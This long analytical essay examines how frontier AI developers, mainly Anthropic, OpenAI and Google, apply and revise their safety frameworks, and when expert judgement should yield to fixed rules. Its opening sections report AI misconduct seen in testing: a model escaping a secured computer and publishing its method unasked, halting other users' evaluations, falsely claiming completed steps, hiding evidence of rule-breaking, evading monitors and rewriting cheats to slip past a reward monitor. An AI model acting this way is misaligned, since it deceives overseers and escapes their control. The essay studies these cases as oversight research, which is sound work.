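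Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of real requests from internal coding work and monitored what it did. They checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and ran a version of their automated audit that suppressed its awareness that it might be being tested. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the restriction.

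The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. But it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and it was better than its predecessor at completing a side task without a monitor noticing.

The worst behaviour appeared only after more staff began using the model. A tester asked one early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked to stop one evaluation, the model shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In a few cases it broke a rule and tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and admitted it had not known how risky those versions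 were when it first deployed them.

In a later review of the exercise, Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model enough on long tasks, which were its main concern. The automated auditor had trouble simulating very long work sessions. Restricting access to a small group also reduced the variety of situations the model encountered, and the time limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

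Rare behaviour was also hard to detect. During internal testing, Anthropic found attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic said it generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts for its entire alignment assessment, so 300,000 is around the upper end of that range.

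The review was a real gate because the model could not do agentic work until it was over. However, Anthropic describes it as a new step prompted by what it saw during training, and does not attribute it to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also didn't publish what result would have kept the restriction in place. This supports the view that experienced staff create safeguards as they go, although working with existing gates may have made it easier to think of another.

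Anthropic judged the exercise worthwhile and promised to repeat it with better preparation and more realistic tests. By August 2026, its risk report had a section on the review before internal deployment, so the improvised step had become part of the company's stated process.

### How internal use changed the training

The incidents also led Anthropic to change how it trained Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes new reinforcement-learning tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, destroying things to get around an obstacle, or doing much more than the task required. Some tasks began with the misbehaviour already done, to teach the model to admit it and avoid making things worse.

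Staff did not reward the model for completing the underlying task, because doing so might have taught it to misbehave less visibly. They also made the new tasks unlike the company's alignment tests. If the model had trained on tasks similar to the tests, a better score might have meant only that it had learned to pass them.

This is better evidence about frontier developers than the OPT-175B logbook. Anthropic's staff learned from using the model that its training had missed a kind of behaviour, and they changed the training before it was finished. No capability threshold required the change, and the framework did not determine the decision. But outsiders have a record of the decision because Anthropic published the account as part of carrying out its policy.

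The same account also describes a technical error that let the software that assigned rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Developers usually try to avoid this, because a model might learn to write reasoning that earns a reward and leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had already released.

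Anthropic's defences against flawed rewards are imperfect. Before training, staff screen tasks for ways the model could earn a reward by cheating. They found and fixed numerous problems but missed others. In a test of the monitoring that runs during training, a key component detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheats often enough for them to be treated as a severe issue. Staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. With up to 50 attempts and feedback from the monitor, it got about 40% of them below that detection threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

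OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 and its stricter alignment requirements during training also came after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. So at both companies, some of the most important safety decisions during training came from experience with an unreleased model, and the main framework didn't prescribe them.

### What outsiders can learn about internal use

Regulators have begun to ask developers about internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how they use a model, including in developing other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what information developers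 should disclose.

They propose questions for developers, such as how long models work without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which internal uses the company prohibits, and whether it has tested models' ability to fool its monitors.

In 2025 Stix and colleagues had already proposed regular reporting and outside oversight of internal deployment, which they defined as use only within the company that developed the model. Charnock and colleagues instead cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues' definition would have stopped covering Mythos Preview once Anthropic gave outside partners access, although Anthropic's staff continued to use the model heavily and the risks inside the company remained.

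Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. Details could reveal valuable methods to competitors, or help an attacker or a misaligned model get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They cite David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading the company's published policy.

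Yet none of their example questions is about why staff chose a particular data mixture or reward. A developer could answer all of them and still leave outsiders knowing little about how it makes most of its training decisions.

A framework that doesn't mention learning rates can't misdescribe how engineers choose them, and few people would want a chief executive to approve every restart of a training run. Leaving out rewards is more serious, because a badly chosen reward can teach a model to flatter users or hide what it is doing. But the omission makes a framework incomplete rather than false, unless the company presents it as covering more than it does. Anthropic comes close to doing so when it describes its policy as establishing how it makes development decisions, since the policy covers some decisions about whether to continue and under what protections, but not how Anthropic makes its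 models.

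## When a framework and practice conflict, which one changes

A developer whose conduct doesn't match its framework can correct the conduct or rewrite the framework. Anthropic's choices are the easiest to follow, because the company has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and logs the changes. The evidence about OpenAI and Google comes mainly from disputes in which outsiders accused them of breaking a promise.

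A company may rewrite a standard in good faith because it has learned that the rule was bad, just as Petra learned from her drawings that she had set the wrong problem. But designers also drop requirements to save an idea they like, and a company might do the same to save a launch.

### The lapses of October 2024

Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. When Anthropic replaced that policy in October 2024, it reported that it had finished the latest round three days late and that staff had used the extra time to draw out the models' abilities better. The new version extended the interval to six months. According to the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing.

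The old policy also named placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work on its own. Staff replaced them with tasks they considered a better measure of the same standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, the company should have amended the text first. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity and stopped specifying tests in advance.

Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

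The last lapse concerned a safety buffer, which required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish this, and Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict this precisely with its techniques. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

In three of these four cases, Anthropic changed the text to fit what staff had done or could do. In the fourth, the missing test techniques, it mainly promised to change its practice. The lapses were small and the explanations are believable, especially for the buffer, since a company can't follow a rule that requires knowledge nobody has. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

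Version 2.0 also changed rules that nobody had broken. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and acquire resources would have triggered the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had first set didn't call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

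### Two changes before the first use of ASL-3

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its framework, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards. Less than two months later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Under the old promise, it would have needed to define the tests for ASL-4 by then.

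Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It changed a footnote about which attackers the security standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it could stop, say, an expert engineer with authorised access from copying the weights.

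Anthropic's reason was that the danger from a model that can help novices make weapons comes mostly from large numbers of people using it without restrictions, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft of the model's weights. It thought the few employees who could steal the weights would add little to the risk. For models that automate research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model itself.

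The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A company can fix a jailbreak, but if a thief publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without restrictions from then on. Karnofsky's objection that such protection was unrealistic in the time available may also have influenced the decision. The log includes only the argument about risk, so it is probably a simplified account of the discussion.

Anthropic didn't violate the old footnote, because it changed the text before the standard applied. Nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version.

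### Why Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed the sentence, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and added risk reports and a roadmap of public goals for safety.

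Anthropic said that three problems together made the old structure unworkable. Its tests were inconclusive, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

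Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that he was correcting design flaws. He didn't think the risk from current models had become high, and he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He thought that if Anthropic paused, some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and the public would think the company was raising a false alarm because the evidence of danger was so unclear. He also expected staff to assess risks more honestly if an unwelcome conclusion no longer obliged the company to stop.

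He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the policy's escape clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. He decided against this because other developers might learn that they could abandon a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

Earlier versions of that clause suggest that Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong protections.

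The GovAI analysts disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They viewed it more favourably after studying it, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they valued the risk reports, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

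Other critics think Anthropic drops its commitments as they begin to constrain it. They give little weight to the defence that readers misunderstood the old promise, since Anthropic wrote it and did little to correct the misunderstanding. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had always intended the policy to be "a living document". This is true, but it doesn't answer these critics, who object to when the policy changes and in what direction.

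### What else changed in version 3.0

The critics' case is strongest for a less noticed change, the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold and the written safety case that came with it. Version 3.0 dropped both two weeks after Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the more capable Mythos Preview went into wide internal use. Anthropic therefore removed the constraint just as it was about to become harder to avoid, although Karnofsky's year of work on the policy makes it unlikely that the company rewrote it for one model.

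GovAI also noticed that the new version no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic didn't explain the omission. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company has not written the caution it showed with Mythos Preview into its policy.

The roadmap was supposed to keep up the pressure that the threat of a pause had once provided. On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined, with a deadline of January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so this seems to have been a real target. By 2 April,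 less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had also met goals to launch a set of security research projects and complete an internal report. Both were probably well advanced when the company announced them.

### Whether Anthropic published its Mythos discussion on time

The first dispute over compliance with version 3.0 began within two months. It concerned the discussion that Anthropic had to publish when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. For certain models used only internally, the deadline was 30 days after Anthropic determined that they posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it announced the model.

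Some of the companies that joined Project Glasswing at its launch had already been using the model for weeks. Critics argued that this earlier access was a public deployment and that Anthropic had therefore published the discussion late. They pointed out that Anthropic cited the rule about public deployment as its reason for publishing, even though on 7 April it was giving access only to selected organisations. If that access counted as public, they saw no principled reason why the earlier access did not.

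On the opposing reading, a company deploys a model publicly only when members of the public can use it. By that definition, Mythos Preview had not been publicly deployed, so the discussion could not have been late. A defender of this reading suggested that Anthropic might have written the awkward passage while it still planned a general release, or copied it from an earlier document. The reading uses the more ordinary meaning of "public", but it leaves the policy without a rule for models that only chosen customers can use. It also requires readers to set aside Anthropic's own explanation.

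The 30-day rule is harder to apply. Internal use began on 24 February, so if Anthropic had already determined that the model qualified, the discussion was due in late March and was late. If Anthropic determined this on or after 8 March, or never did, the discussion was on time. The policy set no deadline for making the determination. Anthropic described the risk of misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models, which may or may not count as a significant additional risk.

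The complaint about early access for partners is therefore stronger than the one about internal use, though neither is conclusive. Even the critics thought the delay did little harm. They worried more that a company unable to follow its own checklist might do worse with harder decisions.

Anthropic didn't address the dispute in its change log. When it revised the rules on these discussions in May, in version 3.3, it described the change there only as a refinement. Under the current wording, an internal model qualifies if its risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of every model the company has publicly analysed. The comparison is now clearly with other models, but the policy still doesn't define public deployment or specify when Anthropic must decide whether a model qualifies.

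### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public report, but lowered the requirement for sharing the complete version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 staff.

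Version 3.4 also changed the research threshold again. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed the same. It meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement. The change took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date for the models in Anthropic's next risk report.

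METR later reviewed that assessment with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure seems to be relative to progress without AI, which isn't enough on its own to meet the threshold under the July wording.

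Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The admission is also evidence against the suspicion that the company narrowed the definition in July to avoid ever meeting the threshold.

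However, crossing the threshold now required much less of Anthropic. GovAI notes that the threshold's February wording had previously been Anthropic's definition of AI R&D-5, one of the highest levels in the old policy. Karnofsky had expected a model at that level to require a pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue security and monitoring goals and, in some cases, obtain an outside review. The old rule might not have applied yet, because it concerned what an existing model could do. Even so, less than nine months after removing the implied promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met a similar threshold.

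The company slowed down anyway. By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models, postponed full internal use of one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

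None of these measures were in the policy, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. For now, the company can shorten them without amending its framework.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for the industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that once AI starts improving itself, it might need only six more model generations to reach a decisive level, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days. Anthropic has shown that it will accept some delay without a binding rule, but that it will choose a shorter one than its chief executive recommends.

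### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Critics said the clause invites a race to the bottom. The promised acknowledgement should let outsiders know when OpenAI uses the clause, but OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions are met.

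A sharper conflict arose in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to address misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, as well as misuse by customers. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken California law.

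According to *Fortune*, OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, but indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, suggested that the model lacked it. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied with the law and that it planned to clarify the text. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

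OpenAI may be describing its original intention accurately. But readers learned of the extra condition only once a model had met the published one, and the company proposed changing the framework's text rather than the safeguards. It had been cautious in deciding that the model might be dangerous, but then interpreted narrowly what that decision required.

Google's case concerned a promise outside its framework. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short card after 22 days and a more detailed one after 34. Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians, accused it of breaking the transparency commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

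Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model and was honouring its commitments, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. As with Mythos Preview, the dispute was about what counts as a release. But millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so calling it experimental did little to reduce any danger. Google eventually published the information, which brought its practice closer to its promise, but only after the public had been using the model for weeks.

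### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the Midas Project could make an accusation but not obtain a ruling.

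A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore gives a company that expects to break one of its own rules a reason to change the rule first. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a detailed promise is easier to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to the Californian law, and it places similar duties on large developers. Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to write and follow a safety framework, give the European Commission's AI Office access to it, and report to the office on each model's risks. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

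These laws cover somewhat different risks and ask for different documents. For example, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the Californian law sets numerical thresholds for casualties and damage. Anthropic says it keeps its legal duties in separate documents so that the policy can focus on the measures it considers most important. This reason is sensible, but if the compliance document is the framework the law refers to, separation also lets a company make its voluntary policy more ambitious and revise it more freely without risking a penalty each time it falls short.

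OpenAI published a compliance document three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. No public evidence connects the two, and the European rules alone would have given OpenAI a reason to publish it. But the outcome of a similar dispute in the future may depend on which document a court treats as the company's framework.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was foreseeable. A state could make the same allegations against a company with no published framework, so a court could decide the case, as reported, without ruling on whether OpenAI followed its own policy.

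### Learning or accommodation

Three questions can help distinguish learning from accommodation, in which a company makes a change to spare itself a burden. Did the company make the change before the constraint applied? Did it tighten anything? Did it disclose any lapse? These questions are inferred from the design studies and are not an established method.

Each question has a weakness. A company can change a rule days before it applies, so it matters when staff could foresee the constraint. It can add an easy duty while removing a demanding one. It can also be open about a change that makes the public less safe.

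| Case | What moved | Before the constraint applied? | Tightened anything? | Disclosed? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lapses, October 2024 | Mostly text | No | Yes, compliance tracking and a new threshold | Yes, by Anthropic | Mostly learning |
| Next-level tests, March 2025 | Text | Yes, by under two months | Yes, new thresholds | Yes, in the log | Unclear |
| Insider footnote, May 2025 | Text | Yes, by eight days | No | Yes, in the log | Leans to accommodation |
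| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Text | Yes for a pause; barely for entry-level research | Yes, reporting | Yes, at length | Mixed |
| Mythos discussion, April 2026 | Text, a month later | No | Partly, clearer wording | Outsiders raised it | Unclear |
| Research threshold, July 2026 | Text | Disputed | No | Yes, in the log | Unclear |
| Anthropic's delays, November 2026 | Practice | Not required | Yes | Yes | Learning, but not yet in the policy |
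| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | Text | Yes | Only conditions on its use | Yes | Advance accommodation |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's reading of the text | No | No | OpenAI gave its reading; outsiders alleged a breach | Leans to accommodation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Practice, late | No | No | Outsiders raised it | Late compliance |

Version 3.0 is a mixed case because it changed several things at once. The risk reports gave outsiders information that no earlier version had required, and METR's disagreement about the July models is an early example of outsiders using it. Removing the entry-level research threshold looks much more like accommodation. When a company bundles changes like this, it is hard to judge any one of them by the reasons the company gives for the whole set.

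The test is least certain where the order of events inside the company is unknown. If Anthropic's staff proposed the insider footnote months before they chose ASL-3 for Opus 4, the change would look more like a considered view of the risk. If they proposed it after finding that they couldn't meet the old standard, it would be accommodation even if their argument was correct. The public log gives the date each version took effect, but not when anyone first proposed the change.

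## Whether rules fixed in advance should override expert judgement

That developers rely on judgement, and sometimes rewrite a rule days before it applies, doesn't mean they should. Someone could fully accept Schön's account of how practitioners think and still want a framework to restrain them, just as a speed limit restrains drivers who judge the road well.

The case for binding rules is that people judge a model while under pressure to release it. The company has already paid for it, customers are waiting, and a rival may release something better next week. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because staff can look harder at bad news than at good news, as Anthropic did when it followed up only with the surveyed employees whose answers implied more risk. Someone who writes a rule a year earlier doesn't know which launch it will stop, so they have less to gain from a convenient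 answer.

Committing to a rule in advance makes sense when the decision-maker's judgement will later be clouded and they will learn nothing they need to know in the meantime. Odysseus was in this position when he had his crew tie him to the mast, knowing the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. The case is less clear for AI developers, who by the time of a release are under more pressure than when they wrote the rule but also know much more about the model.

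Many supporters of binding rules favour them mainly because a catastrophe cannot be undone. OpenAI could start withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, but a company that misjudged the danger of an engineered virus would learn of its mistake too late to correct it.

### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition often served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right and found, contrary to their expectations, that they mostly agreed.

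They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking these nurses about specific cases, and a training programme then taught them to other nurses. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature.

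Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could foresee how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein therefore treat confidence as a poor guide to whether a judgement is right, and recommend looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

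A person skilled at one task may not be skilled at a similar one. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his hunches came true because he was infecting them.

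### Which AI decisions provide that feedback

Kahneman and Klein did not write about AI developers, so applying their conditions here is an inference. Engineers who restart training runs come closest to meeting those conditions, because they make many restarts and soon see whether the loss recovers after each one.

Judgements about a model's character may qualify too. Staff talk to one model after another for months, and millions of people react within days of a release. They did so after the GPT-4o update, which had struck some testers as slightly off. But this feedback isn't always reliable. Users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, so a tester who learned only from those ratings would have developed the wrong instinct.

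Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, and the case for trusting that judgement is mixed. Staff who worked with the model every day could see where it failed, but they had no comparable experience of AI doubling the pace of research, which was the other half of the threshold.

Catastrophic misuse meets neither condition. No developer has seen a released model lead to a mass-casualty attack, so nobody has been able to learn what the warning signs look like. Developers learn very little from uneventful releases. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would still get through twenty releases without one about 82% of the time (0.99^20), and its staff might reasonably feel that they had become good at judging which models were safe to release.

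A written rule would not necessarily do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. But Kahneman and Klein agree that a formula needs a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar past cases, and conditions that won't soon change. A capability threshold for biological weapons has none of these, and is itself a judgement that a few people made earlier and wrote down.

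Writing a judgement down can still help, because people are inconsistent. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A framework might make a company's decisions more consistent without adding any knowledge, provided that new AI models resemble the ones it was written for.

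### When trial and error fails

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, also starts from the lack of feedback. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, roughly as Quist does with his drawings of the school. Wentworth argues that if this method works for making AI safe, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

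Testing can miss a problem that takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of ordinary length would have revealed what lead did to people over decades. Testing can also miss a problem because nobody thinks to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who gets an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb.

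People sometimes hide problems, often without meaning to. In another of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the programs fail silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers are worse off. Wentworth thinks this happens at every level of large organisations, even when no employee intends it.

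These examples are a serious problem for relying on reflective practice alone, because a designer can't respond to a consequence that nobody sees. They are nearly as serious a problem for binding rules, and one of them, the executive's bonus scheme, is itself a fixed rule. Whoever writes a threshold must also anticipate the right question, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks when Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at them.

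Wentworth mainly asks whether training can give AI systems the right aims, and doesn't estimate how often trial and error will fail. Many failures at AI companies so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face, have been visible enough to act on.

### The Challenger launch

NASA had elaborate rules for launching the space shuttle and mostly followed them, but it still lost Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals called O-rings should have closed. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F.

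The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records expecting to find that managers had broken the safety rules. She found instead that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it. *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, compares Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia and explains both accidents partly by what she calls the normalization of deviance.

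The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it first did, engineers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. That decision became a precedent, so similar damage on later flights looked normal. When somewhat worse damage caused no accident, engineers came to see that as normal too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' record of past flights to "an elastic waistband". NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts, and in the month before the launch it closed the problem in its reporting system.

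All this went through the Flight Readiness Review, a formal process with four levels in which anyone could challenge the engineering. The review didn't stop the drift, because reviewers at the higher levels depended on the project's own engineers for their information. Vaughan says that following all the rules convinced people they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. In the board's view, collecting signatures from everyone responsible had in effect eliminated accountability.

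On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people held a teleconference about the cold. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but this time managers wanted them to prove that it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had no figures and could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers then conferred separately, voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation.

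A supporter of binding rules can point to the original specification, which allowed no damage to the O-rings. If NASA had treated that as a condition of flight, it would have had to fix the joint long before 1986. People under schedule pressure weakened the standard by judging each flight separately. But someone who trusts expert judgement can point to Boisjoly, who was right but could not meet the formal standard of proof. The board thought qualitative and intuitive evidence should have counted for more when so much was uncertain.

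Both readings are partly right. The engineers judged well on the night before the launch but had judged poorly for years before that. The most damaging problem seems to be that the people who needed to launch could both move the standard and decide who had to prove what. An AI developer can do the same, as Anthropic did when it stopped treating the automated-research threshold as crossed whenever there was doubt. Anthropic publishes such changes, which is better than hiding them, but openness may not be enough, since people inside NASA knew about the O-ring problem.

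The rule was harder to apply than it looks in hindsight. The shuttle had faults on every mission, and a rule that grounded it for each one might have ended the programme. Flights with O-ring damage were often followed by flights without it. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier missions, which would happen about 38% of the time even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster. The board's report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

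### How a strict rule can distort the evidence

Karnofsky reports feeling pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds, which suggests that binding rules can also distort judgement. Crossing a threshold implied a pause, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to be rid of it.

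GovAI describes the same incentive and points out that it could mislead outsiders about the risk. The policy's escape clause would not have solved this. If Anthropic had left the promise to pause in its policy and then used the clause to avoid pausing, it would still have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the danger, whether or not that was true.

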